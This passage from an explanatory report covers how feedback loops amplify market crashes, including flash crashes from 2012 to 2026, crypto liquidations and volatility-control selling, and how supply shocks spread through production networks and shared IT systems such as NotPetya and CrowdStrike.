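A line of algebra, much simpler than their model, shows how strong the loop can become. Suppose that with a full book, a typical minute's orders move the price by 0.1%. After a move of *m* per cent, traders withdraw enough bids and offers to make the price impact 1 + 5*m* times as large. The size of the next move is then

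0.1 × (1 + 5*m*) = 0.1 + 0.5*m*.

With a feedback gain of 0.5, the moves settle at 0.2% a minute, twice what they would be if traders left their orders alone. If the number of incoming orders doubles, the formula becomes 0.2 + *m* and the gain rises to 1, so the moves keep growing until the order book is empty. This can happen even when the incoming orders are random, with no trend followers or indebted funds among the traders placing them.

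Fosset and colleagues' simulated order book has the same kind of threshold. The market remains stable if traders respond weakly to past price changes, but a liquidity crisis is certain to happen eventually if they respond strongly enough. Real markets are usually calm but sometimes crash, so they don't clearly fit either case.

Fosset and colleagues suggest three explanations. The market may always sit just below the threshold, the strength of traders' responses may vary and occasionally cross it, or traders may respond disproportionately to large moves. As an example of the third, if a move of *m*% in one minute leads to a move of (0.1 + 2*m*²)% in the next, the market normally settles at about 0.14% a minute. A shock that causes a move of 0.3% dies away, but one that causes a move of 0.4% leads to ever larger moves. Under this third explanation, the market can be well below the threshold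 on an ordinary day and still crash after a large enough shock. Economists could then learn little about the risk of a crash from estimates of *n* based on ordinary trading, even if they agreed on how to make them.

### Why a matching price path is weak evidence

The formula for total movement, *s* / (1 − *g*), shows why a crash's cause is hard to identify. A 10% fall could come from a 1% shock with a gain of 0.9, or from a 5% shock with a gain of 0.5. The gain could come from trend followers, indebted funds or market makers who withdraw their bids. A record of prices shows only the 10% fall, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Limits on borrowing, for example, would do little to keep market makers from withdrawing.

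Researchers often judge a simulated market by whether its prices show the clustered volatility and frequent large moves seen in real markets. This test cannot settle the debate over high-frequency traders' role in flash crashes. The market simulated by Jacob Leal and colleagues passed it both with and without high-frequency traders, but had flash crashes only when they were present.

Choi and Choi complain that researchers have long confused calibration with validation. Calibration means choosing settings that make a model's output resemble real data, while validation means checking whether the model is right for its purpose. Gao and colleagues' settings show why the difference matters. They calibrated their model separately for each day from 3 to 6 May 2010, and it fit the first three days about equally well. Yet the setting for the fast trend followers' demand was 0.03 on Monday, 0.68 on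 Tuesday and 0.06 on Wednesday. Real traders are unlikely to have changed that much overnight and then changed back. More likely, very different mixtures of traders can produce similar price statistics.

Gao and colleagues also had to give their value traders an estimate of the E-mini's value, which they made by smoothing the actual price. This is part of the reason the simulated price follows the real one on an ordinary day.

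Their simulation of the crash is a better test in one respect, since they used only data from before 12:30 pm to choose the settings for 6 May. But they added the large seller themselves and gave the market makers inventory limits because the official report had described such behaviour. The simulation shows that the official explanation could produce a crash of roughly the right kind, though it does not rule out other explanations.

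A stronger test would compare a model with records not used to build it. If forced selling drove a crash, the funds closest to their borrowing limits should have sold first. If market makers left because they had bought too much, each should have withdrawn its bids as its inventory peaked. If they left because prices had become volatile, even those with no inventory should have withdrawn. Menkveld and Yueshen blame a broken link between markets, which Gao and colleagues' simulation cannot represent because it has only one market.

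## Sudden crashes in other markets, 2012–2026

Researchers can use later crashes to test explanations they had based on a single event, the 2010 flash crash. These crashes happened in bonds, currencies and cryptocurrencies as well as shares, and their triggers ranged from a false news report to a typing mistake. In some cases, investigators examined detailed trading records and still found no single cause.

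### Knight Capital's faulty program

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on unintended trades. Its mistake is a useful contrast because it did not become a cascade.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still contained a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had reused the old feature's on-switch for the new code, so on 1 August some customers' orders started the old feature on that server instead.

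A feature in Knight Capital's trading program had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't test the feature again. As a result, a server running the feature kept sending orders after customers had received their shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares over 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case.

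The errors did move prices. In 37 of the companies, the share price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But Knight's unwanted purchases, about $3.5 billion in 80 companies, were mostly offset by $3.15 billion of unwanted sales in the other 74. The net purchases of about $350 million put little pressure on the market as a whole. The faulty server's orders also didn't depend on other traders' reactions, and ended when Knight stopped sending them.

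### A false report of an explosion

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The main US share indexes fell by 1% within minutes, KQED (2013) reported. S&P 500 companies temporarily lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Miedema in *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack*. Prices recovered just as quickly after the Associated Press and the White House denied the report.

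Selling shares on news of an attack is sensible, even if the news turns out to be false. It is less clear whether automated traders made the fall worse. News companies were already selling feeds that scored the words in their articles so that programs could trade on the scores. But Fortune's *Tweet retreat did high frequency reading crash the market* (2013) reported an analysis by Eric Hunsader, the head of Nanex, who found that high-frequency traders did not react until 15 seconds after the post. Most trading programs respond to data within milliseconds, so Hunsader thinks people sold first and programs then followed the falling price.

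The delay supports his view but doesn't prove it, because a firm could have set its program to wait until prices confirmed the news. A week later, the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, cited the episode as a reason to consider new rules for automated trading. In September, the CFTC began a public consultation with its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013).

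### Twelve minutes in the US Treasury market

Prices can also rise suddenly without a clear reason. On 15 October 2014, this happened to US government bonds (Treasuries), which trade in one of the most liquid markets in the world. Between 9:33 and 9:45 am in New York, the yield on the ten-year Treasury fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. Bond yields fall when prices rise, so a drop of that size means prices rose by roughly 1.4%.

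Weak retail sales figures had pushed yields down an hour earlier, but no news explained the sudden jump and reversal. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint staff report with four other agencies, used data on individual firms' trades in bonds and bond futures and found no single cause. No trade was exceptionally large, few stop orders took effect, and no group of traders changed its overall position by much during the 12 minutes.

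The order books had thinned out over the previous hour. As the jump began, two market orders bought futures on about $500 million of bonds. Orders of this size were common, but this time traders did not fully replace the offers the orders had used up. Banks widened the gap between their bids and offers, and for short periods offered few or no bonds for sale. Principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and often use fast programs, kept theirs narrow but offered smaller amounts.

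Principal trading firms normally accounted for more than half of trading. While the price was rising, their share reached almost 74% in the ten-year bond and 68% in its futures. Some of their programs were acting as market makers, selling to people who wanted to buy. Others were buying aggressively, mostly to add to positions they already held. Together, these trades hardly changed the firms' combined holdings.

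Any study that judges a group of traders by its total holdings can miss offsetting trades within it. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders held few contracts in the 2010 crash, but some of their programs could still have pushed the price while others in the group traded against them.

Some firms were trading with themselves, perhaps because one of a firm's programs accepted another's offer. These trades made up almost 15% of trading in the ten-year bond as the price rose. They left the firm's holdings unchanged but added to the volume and buying pressure that other traders could see. The staff could not tell whether these trades contributed to the jump.

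Futures traders could see only the ten best price levels on each side of the order book. At about 9:39, the price of 30-year bond futures had risen far enough to bring several large sell orders into view, and it then started to fall. Most of those orders never traded. Programs that responded to the visible imbalance could have caused the reversal, although the staff established only that the orders came into view at about the same time as the price turned.

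### Sterling after midnight

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar in less than 40 seconds. BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), the official account from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, gives these prices from one of the main trading platforms:

| Time in London | Dollars per pound | What happened |
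|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | 1.260 | Heavy selling began |
| 00:07:15 | 1.240 | The futures exchange paused trading for ten seconds |
| 00:07:34 | 1.200 | Bids ran out on several platforms |
| 00:07:41 | 1.149 | The pound reached its lowest price on this platform |
| 00:08–00:09 | 1.20–1.22 | Prices partly recovered |

Early commentators blamed a Financial Times article about Brexit, but the newspaper published it ten seconds after the fall began, and its contents were not new.

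BIS thinks options played an important part. Banks that have sold put options on the pound protect themselves by selling pounds as the price falls, much as portfolio insurers sold shares in 1987. Records from 12 banks suggested option hedging and customers' orders, including stop orders, could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion between the highest and lowest prices. In the ten minutes around the crash, only about £2 billion changed hands on the two platforms BIS studied.

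These figures show how much the banks might have had to sell because of their positions, not how much they actually sold. But the need for further sales levelled off at about the price where the pound stopped falling, as one would expect if forced selling had driven it down.

The pause in futures trading may have worsened the crash. Some market makers based their currency prices on futures prices, so the pause made it harder for them to know what to offer. BIS could not separate the pause's effect from that of the large price moves just before it. Some firms withdrew for up to 30 minutes, and many needed a person to restart their programs. Some of the staff on duty at that hour were in Asia and had little experience trading sterling.

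By 00:20, the pound had settled about 2.2% below its starting price. BIS concluded that several factors together caused the crash. It found little evidence of a typing error or market abuse but could not rule out either.

### The yen and the Australian dollar

On 3 January 2019, the yen rose 3% against the US dollar in about 30 seconds. US markets had closed for the day, Tokyo had not yet opened, and Japanese banks were on holiday. Apple had recently lowered its sales forecast, but exchange rates had moved little in response.

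The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019) identifies small Japanese investors as likely contributors to the yen's sudden rise. Many had bet on currencies with higher interest rates than the yen. When the yen rose and their losses passed a set limit, their brokers automatically closed the positions by buying yen. These purchases pushed the yen up further and brought other investors closer to their limits.

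About 30 seconds after the yen's jump, the Australian dollar, which these investors also held, began to fall against the US dollar, losing 3%. It was soon about 7% lower against the yen. Some market makers' programs had probably switched themselves off because conditions were so unusual, and trend-following programs may have added to the yen buying. Both currencies reversed about half of their moves within minutes.

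This explanation fits the pattern, but the public data cover only what Japanese investors held beforehand, not when brokers closed those positions. The New York Fed's *Anatomy of flash events* puts the main move in the yen at six minutes, presumably measured from an earlier starting point, and the one in sterling in 2016 at 15 seconds. A slower move leaves more time for one forced trade to set off another.

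### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader entered the amount in the box for the number of units, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how part of the order reached the market.

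Citigroup's system showed 711 warnings in a single window, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that traders could override. Other controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and the remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it in small pieces over the rest of the day. Further controls suspended many of these sales. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest.

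Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reported that Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8% and that European shares briefly lost €300 billion in value. The shares soon recovered most of that value, but Citigroup lost $48 million.

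Knight's unwanted trades in 2012 had left it with positions almost five times as large as Citigroup's in 2022, but Knight's purchases and sales nearly cancelled out, while Citigroup only sold. Other firms' selling may also have deepened the 2022 fall. John Plassard, a director at the investment firm Mirabaud, blamed "all the algorithms and stops that were triggered". That is plausible, but the regulators' cases concerned Citigroup's controls, and measuring how other firms reacted would require their trading records.

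The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it another £33.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) found that the London desk had no fixed limit on the total value of such an order, although the New York desk did. The team that normally watched for these errors was on leave, and the team covering for it failed to react to 284 alerts.

### Forced liquidation on crypto exchanges

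Crypto exchanges close customers' losing positions automatically, as the Japanese brokers did. Much of the trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and have no end date. Suppose bitcoin costs $100,000 and a trader buys a contract on a tenth of a bitcoin, worth $10,000. Details vary between exchanges, but a typical liquidation goes like this:

1. The trader deposits $1,000 as margin, which is money the exchange can use to cover losses. The position is worth ten times the margin, so the trader's leverage is ten.
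2. The exchange requires the trader's remaining margin to stay above a minimum, say 1% of the position's value. This sets a liquidation price of $90,909. At that price, the trader has lost $909 and has $91 left.
3. If bitcoin falls to the liquidation price, the exchange takes over the contract and sells it without asking the trader. If the sale price is below $90,000, the loss is larger than the deposit, and the exchange covers the difference from an insurance fund.
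4. If the fund cannot cover the losses, the exchange closes profitable positions on the other side, often starting with the traders who have the most profit and leverage. Suppose the price has reached $85,000. A trader who bet on a fall when bitcoin cost $100,000 should be $15,000 ahead for each bitcoin. If the exchange closes the position at $90,000, the trader gets only $10,000.

Higher leverage brings the forced sale closer:

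| Leverage | Fall in price that triggers a sale |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19.2% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.0% |
| 50 | 1.0% |

A 1% fall in price forces out traders with 50x leverage. If selling their contracts pushes the price down another 3%, traders with 20x leverage are forced out too. How much the forced selling amplifies the initial fall therefore depends on how many positions have liquidation prices just below the current price.

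Closing profitable positions stops part of this process, because the exchange cancels winning contracts against losing ones without selling anything in the order book. But it can also cause new sales. A trader who owns bitcoin may have bet on a fall as protection. If the exchange closes that bet, the trader loses that protection and may sell the bitcoin.

Late on Friday 10 October 2025, crypto prices plunged after President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods. By the following day, exchanges had forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions, including some profitable ones. That figure is the value of the positions, not the amount traders lost. With leverage of ten, for example, $19 billion of positions would need only $1.9 billion of margin. The figure also doesn't measure forced selling, because closing a bet on falling prices requires a purchase. To work out how much of the fall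 came from liquidations, researchers would need to know when each exchange sent its orders and how many bids were left at the time.

Smaller crashes are fairly common in this market. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, looked for falls of more than 3% within five minutes in bitcoin perpetual futures and identified 66 crash-like events between June 2020 and December 2024. In 43 of them, the price then recovered at least half of its loss.

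Pham and colleagues also built a simulated market that crashed in 17.6% of runs. They estimated that lower leverage would cut the crash rate to 13.6%, while less one-sided trading would make little difference. However, they calculated "leverage" from the speed and acceleration of price changes, not from how much traders had borrowed, so the result provides little evidence about whether limits on borrowing would prevent crashes.

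### Funds that sell after prices move

Some investment funds also follow rules that make them sell during a fall. A volatility-control fund tries to keep the swings in its own value at a chosen level, so it holds more shares in calm markets and fewer in turbulent ones. A simple version of the rule is

proportion held in shares = target volatility / recent volatility.

Suppose a fund has $100 million and a volatility target of 10%. If recent volatility is 12.5%, it holds $80 million of shares. Share prices then fall by 5% and recent volatility doubles to 25%. The fund now has $96 million, of which $76 million is in shares, but the rule allows only 40%, or $38.4 million, so it has to sell $37.6 million. A sudden rise in prices could also make it sell, because volatility measures the size of price moves and not their direction.

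A leveraged fund promises its investors a multiple of the market's daily return. To provide three times the return, a fund with $100 million needs a position worth $300 million. If the market falls by 5%, the fund loses $15 million and has $85 million left. It now needs a position of $255 million but has one of $285 million, so it sells $30 million, usually before the end of the day.

Funds that bet against the market add to these sales. A fund with $100 million that promises twice the opposite of the market's return starts with a $200 million bet on a fall. After the market falls 5%, the fund has $110 million and needs a bet of $220 million, but its existing bet has shrunk to $190 million, so it has to sell another $30 million.

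By the autumn of 2026, volatility-control funds held unusually large amounts of shares. HedgeCo.Net's *Volatility-Control Funds Neared Record Equity Exposure, Raising Selloff Risk* (2026) reported estimates from the bank Barclays that a typical fund with a 10% volatility target had about 88% of its money in shares. If this proportion is the target divided by recent volatility, that implies volatility of about 11.4%, and a rise to 25% would cut the proportion to 40%. Barclays estimated that a drop below 40% would require such funds to sell more than $100 billion of shares in total, while even calmer markets would lead them to buy only about $25 billion. These figures are forecasts of the trades the rules would require, and the effect on prices would also depend on how quickly the funds sold and whether other investors expected it.

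Software vendors' blogs describe crashes that language-model agents supposedly caused in February and March 2026. These stories remain unconfirmed, and a vendor's blog is weak evidence without trading records or an account from a regulator or exchange.

### Thin hours, withdrawn quotes and linked markets

Sterling and the yen crashed at hours when few people trade them, Citigroup's error came on a UK holiday, and the crypto crash of October 2025 began after US stock markets had closed for the weekend. When there are fewer bids, each forced sale moves the price further. The BIS thought the sterling market would probably have been more resilient during the main trading day. But sudden price moves also happen at busy times. Treasury prices jumped on a busy morning, and the false tweet appeared in the middle of the US trading day.

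In most of these events, market makers withdrew or reduced their bids and offers, though not always at the same stage. In the Treasury market, the order book thinned before the jump. *Flash crashes on sovereign bond markets* (Bouveret, Haferkorn and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in two flash events in German and Italian government bonds. In the sterling crash, however, the gap between bids and offers hardly changed during the first 11 seconds of heavy selling. Withdrawn bids and offers can therefore make a market vulnerable to a crash or deepen one that has already begun.

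Researchers disagree about whether high-frequency traders help during sudden crashes. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) found in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* that these traders used up liquidity when it was most needed, while slower traders bought at the lower prices. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) found in *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* that high-frequency traders on Nasdaq, a US stock exchange, tended to help during very brief crashes. The two studies may have captured different kinds of crash. The Treasury data suggest that the term "high-frequency trader" may also cover programs that do opposite things, in which case their overall effect would depend on the mix of programs in each market.

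The effects of links between markets also varied from crash to crash. The yen's jump seems to have spread to the Australian dollar, while the sterling crash hardly affected other currencies. Halting trading in only one of several linked markets may have worsened the sterling crash, and BIS suspected the same of the fall in US shares on 24 August 2015. Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation of the 2010 crash, a broken link between markets, does not fit the Treasury event, because prices for Treasury bonds and futures jumped while staying closely linked throughout those 12 minutes.

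## How supply shocks spread through firms and shared systems, 2011–2025

Shocks spread between traders in a financial market through prices, and between factories and warehouses through goods that fail to arrive. Economists call the firms in an economy and the sales between them a production network. When one firm stops delivering, its customers may have to stop too, and then their customers. A missing part can halt a whole chain of firms even if each one orders exactly what it needs, whereas the bullwhip effect requires orders that vary more than sales.

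How far a supply shock spreads depends largely on whether customers can do without the missing input or buy it elsewhere. A missing brake part stops a carmaker from selling cars even if the part is cheap, while the carmaker can wait months for a consultant's report.

### Why shocks to central suppliers do not average out

Economists long assumed that one firm's troubles hardly matter to a large economy, because other firms' good years offset them. Suppose an economy has *n* sectors of equal size, and the output of each varies independently with a standard deviation of 10%. The standard deviation of total output is then 10% divided by the square root of *n*, which is 1% with 100 sectors and 0.1% with 10,000.

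Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012) showed in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* that shocks to individual sectors do not average out when many sectors depend on the same few suppliers. In the extreme case, one sector supplies all the others, so a bad year there hurts the whole economy, and adding more sectors does not dilute the effect. The number of links between sectors matters less than how unequal they are. If every sector buys equally from every other, shocks still average out.

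The US economy in 1997 was closer to the extreme case than to the equal one, because a few of its 474 industries supplied a disproportionate share of the inputs used by the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues also counted the indirect importance of industries that supply other important suppliers. They estimated that as the number of sectors *n* grows, swings in total output shrink more slowly than 1/*n*^0.15, rather than in proportion to 1/√*n*. Going from 100 sectors to 10,000 would therefore reduce the swings by at most half, rather than by nine-tenths. The estimate assumes that the pattern among the 474 industries also holds when the economy is divided much more finely.

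Rival firms can depend on one another through shared suppliers. In 2008, Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, asked the US Senate to support General Motors and Chrysler. About 80% of Ford's supplier network overlapped with theirs, and he argued that the collapse of either company could disrupt Ford's production within days.

### What natural disasters reveal

The spread of shocks between firms is hard to measure because a recession can reduce sales at both a supplier and its customer. Natural disasters make the measurement easier, since a hurricane hits a supplier for reasons unrelated to its customers' business.

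In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied 41 US disasters between 1980 and 2013 that each caused more than $1 billion in damage. Listed US firms must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, so the researchers could tell who supplied whom. They excluded supplier-customer pairs headquartered within 300 miles of each other, because one disaster might have hit both. Their sample contained 2,051 customer firms.

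After a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' annual sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with an average of about 10%. This effect is large given that the suppliers in the sample accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' cost of goods. The drop was significant only when the supplier made something hard to replace, which Barrot and Sauvagnat judged by the supplier's research spending, by its patents and by whether its industry made differentiated goods. They found no effect on firms that had stopped buying from the supplier or had not yet started, which makes a general fall in demand an unlikely explanation.

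For every $1 of sales that the suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40, and the customers did not make up those sales later. A dollar's worth of parts can go into several dollars' worth of finished goods, so this ratio is not a feedback gain of 2.4. The customers' other suppliers, which the disaster had not hit, also lost sales, because a factory that lacks one part has less use for the rest.

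The earthquake that struck north-east Japan on 11 March 2011 allowed economists to follow a single shock much further. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, used a credit agency's records of about half of all Japanese firms, including their suppliers and customers. They compared firms linked to the disaster area with firms further away in the network:

| Link to a firm in the disaster area | Change in sales growth, in percentage points |
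|---|---|
| Its customers | −3.8 |
| Its customers' customers | −2.8 |
| Its suppliers | −3.1 |
| Its suppliers' suppliers | −2.1 |

The effect on each firm shrank with distance, but a firm usually has more indirect partners than direct ones, so the combined loss need not shrink as quickly.

The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, and their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points. That alone would have lowered national growth by about 0.1 points. Using a model of the whole network, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster lowered national growth by 0.47 points. Without links between firms inside and outside the area, the estimate was 0.21 points, so the links more than doubled the estimated damage.

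Other economists have attributed much of the long fall in Japanese industrial production to a loss of electricity after the disaster. That loss could account for part of the national slowdown, so the 0.47 figure is less certain than the comparison between firms. The comparison is more certain because a nationwide power shortage would have affected firms whether or not they traded with the disaster area.

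### Following one failure through Hungary's firms

Disasters show how much damage spread on a particular occasion, but not which firm's failure would do the most harm. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, tried to find out by simulation. They used Hungarian value-added tax records to reconstruct who sold to whom among 91,595 firms in 2017, then made each firm fail in turn. The simulation works like this:

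1. The chosen firm stops buying and selling.
2. Each of its customers adds up what it still receives of each type of input. The model assumes that customers can replace a supplier more easily if it has a small share of its market.
3. Each customer works out how much it can still produce, and cuts deliveries to all its own customers in proportion.
4. Those customers repeat steps 2 and 3, and so on down the chain.
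5. In a separate calculation, the failed firm's suppliers lose its orders. They produce less and buy less from their own suppliers, and so on up the chain.
6. Once the losses stop changing, the model takes the larger of each firm's two losses. It then adds these up, weighting each firm by its share of total sales.

Step 3 largely determines the result. The model sorts inputs into essential and non-essential ones, and sets a firm's output at the smaller of two amounts:

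- the lowest value of Πₖ / αₖ among the essential inputs
- β + (total non-essential inputs) / α

Πₖ is how much of input *k* the firm has, and αₖ is how much it needs for each unit of output. β is what the firm could produce without any non-essential inputs, and α is set so that it reaches full output when it has all of them. If steel is an essential input, a firm with half its usual steel can make at most half its usual output, even if it has plenty of everything else. Losing a non-essential input reduces its output much less.

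An invented example with four firms shows how much this matters. A sensor maker sells $2 million of sensors a year to a pump maker, which also buys $18 million of castings from a foundry. The pump maker sells $60 million of pumps to a washing-machine maker, which has sales of $120 million and needs a pump for every machine. None of the suppliers has another customer. The sensor maker, which accounts for 1% of the four firms' sales, then fails. These are the annual losses, in millions of dollars:

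| Pump maker's options | Sensor maker | Foundry | Pump maker | Washing-machine maker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot make pumps without the sensors | 2 | 18 | 60 | 120 | 200 (100%) |
| Needs the sensors but can buy half elsewhere | 2 | 9 | 30 | 60 | 101 (51%) |
| Loses output in proportion to its spending on sensors | 2 | 1.8 | 6 | 12 | 21.8 (11%) |
| Can buy all the sensors elsewhere | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (1%) |

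The same small firm fails in every row, but the total loss ranges from 1% to 100%.

The model used by Diem and colleagues would leave out the foundry's losses. It tracks missing goods down the supply chain and missing orders up the chain, but not how a firm that is short of one input orders less from its other suppliers. The researchers acknowledge this gap, and Barrot and Sauvagnat's finding about customers' other suppliers suggests that it matters.

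In the study's main scenario, 32 Hungarian firms each put about 23% of the network's output at risk. Only 165 firms put more than 1% at risk, and the typical firm's failure had almost no effect. About two-thirds of the 32 depended on one another so heavily that the failure of any one stopped the rest, which is why they put nearly identical shares of output at risk. The others, some of them small, were crucial suppliers to that group. Size was therefore a poor guide to which firms were the most dangerous. A second supplier for a few specific parts would make several of the small firms much less dangerous.

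The 23% depends heavily on which inputs the model counts as essential. When Diem and colleagues treated every input as essential for every firm, 66 firms each put about 42% of output at risk. When they treated every input as non-essential, the group of extremely risky firms disappeared. Even the main scenario assumes that a manufacturer needs every type of input it buys from farms, factories, power companies and builders, which must be wrong in many cases. It also assumes that firms have no stocks to draw on. The 23% therefore probably overstates the output that would be lost in a brief stoppage, although the model also omits imports and exports, which could bring in shocks from abroad.

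The ranking also changes quickly. Of the 32 riskiest firms in 2016, only 20 were still in the top group a year later. Industry-wide statistics cannot replace records of individual firms. When Diem and colleagues simulated an 18% cut in the output of Hungary's electronic-component makers, the effects on other industries depended on which component maker bore the loss. More than half of the pairs of firms in that industry shared no type of input.

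### Small delays and the critical buffer

A supply chain can also break down without any firm failing, if deliveries are late and nobody has time to catch up. Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*, modelled this with one rule. Each firm needs deliveries from *K* others before it can start a job, and it has a time buffer, *B*, such as a few days' stock. Its delay is

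delay = (latest supplier's delay − *B*, or zero if that is negative) + new delay.

Suppose a firm has a buffer of four days and waits for five deliveries that arrive 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 days late. The longest delay exceeds the buffer by two days, so the firm starts two days late. If a machine then breaks down for a day, the firm passes on a delay of three days.

Moran and colleagues found that everything depends on whether the buffer is above or below a critical size, *B*꜀. If new delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones rare, the critical size in a very large network satisfies

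*B*꜀ × e^(1 − *B*꜀) = 1 / *K*,

with time measured in units of the average new delay. For an average new delay of one day, the formula gives:

| Deliveries each firm waits for | Critical buffer, in days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 5.7 |

When the buffer is below the critical size, the average delay grows by *B*꜀ − *B* in every round. With five deliveries and a three-day buffer, the whole network falls about one more day behind each round, so after 30 rounds it is about a month late. This can happen without any unusually long new delays, because each firm waits for its slowest supplier and then adds its own delay. The worst delays therefore spread, even though the latest of five new delays averages only about 2.3 days, less than the buffer.

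Delays eventually die out if the buffer is larger than the critical size. But if it is only slightly larger, they first build up into long disruptions of widely varying size. A manager who looked only at a quiet period could easily conclude that the buffer could be cut further.

Cutting inventory saves a firm money, but some of the resulting delays fall on its customers. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) argues that such savings can push a whole system to its critical point without anyone intending it. The review's example of a delay spreading through lean supply chains is the 2021 Suez Canal blockage, when one grounded ship held up traffic for six days. Late deliveries also give firms a reason to rebuild their inventories, and the two pressures together might keep a system close to the critical point instead of pushing it far below.

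Nobody has yet shown that real supply chains are near such a point. Detailed records of firms' deliveries and stocks are rarely available, so Moran and colleagues tested the model on records of who met whom in a high school and a workplace. They found a critical buffer there too, but contacts between people are a weak substitute for deliveries between firms. In the model, every firm also has the same buffer and can never cancel a job or change supplier, which is why delays can grow forever.

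It is less clear whether more suppliers help. In the delay model, each additional delivery is another one the firm must wait for. In *Critical demand in a stochastic model of flows in supply networks* (2025), which models stocks of goods instead of time, broad, short supply chains do better than long, narrow ones. For a real firm, the effect depends on whether the new supplier provides another necessary part or is a second source of a part the firm already buys.

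### The shortages of 2020–2022

During the pandemic, factories and ports closed, households shifted spending from services to goods, and firms that feared shortages ordered more than they needed. Economists have mostly tried to separate the effects of these shocks by studying inflation, because prices are much better recorded than shortages.

Adam Shapiro of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco sorted US consumer purchases by how their prices and quantities moved. An unexpected rise in both suggests higher demand, while a higher price with a lower quantity suggests lower supply. In 2022, he attributed about half of the rise in inflation to supply and about a third to demand, with the rest unclear. Julian di Giovanni and his co-authors used a model of linked industries and countries, and attributed about 60% of US inflation in 2019–2021 to demand and 40% to supply problems that magnified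 it. The studies cover different periods and define supply differently, so they disagree less than they appear to.

Neither study gives a separate figure for over-ordering. If a carmaker orders twice the chips it needs, the extra order does not appear in household spending, but it can still delay another firm's chips. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements argued in late 2021 that such precautionary ordering was making the bottlenecks worse. Their argument is consistent with how ordering rules work, but measuring the effect would require data on firms' orders, including those they later cancelled.

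### Three failures of shared systems

Automation has contributed to some logistics failures by making many operations depend on the same software. The best-documented examples involve cyberattacks and a faulty update, not ordering agents that reacted badly to one another.

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, including Maersk, then the largest container shipping line. The malware copied itself between computers and made their data unusable. Maersk could not take bookings normally, and lorries queued outside port terminals whose staff could not identify containers. The company reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days and estimated its losses at up to $300 million.

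NotPetya spread in a chain reaction, with each infected computer attacking others. Because the computers were not responding to one another's orders or prices, the remedy was to isolate networks rather than change trading or ordering rules. The damage then passed to firms that the malware never reached. Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva estimated that the total fall in profits, including the losses of the victims' customers, was about four times the fall in the victims' own profits. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more, consistent with Barrot and Sauvagnat's results.

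The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was a common-cause failure, in which many computers failed from the same cause and the fault did not have to spread between them. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers an update that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

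The disruption that followed at Delta Air Lines looks more like the delay model. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main competitors recovered sooner. A flight needs an aircraft, pilots and cabin crew in the same place. Delta's crew-tracking software could not keep up with the number of changes, and the backlog prolonged the disruption that the faulty update had started.

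United Natural Foods (UNFI), a large US grocery wholesaler and the main distributor for Whole Foods, discovered an intruder in its network on 5 June 2025 and shut down some of its systems. It could not process and deliver orders normally, and some shops' shelves emptied. The company estimated that the attack cost it $350–400 million in sales. Like the pump maker, the shops depended on one supplier that they could not replace quickly. Some may have placed larger orders with other suppliers, or ordered extra once deliveries resumed, but UNFI's public figures do not show whether they did.

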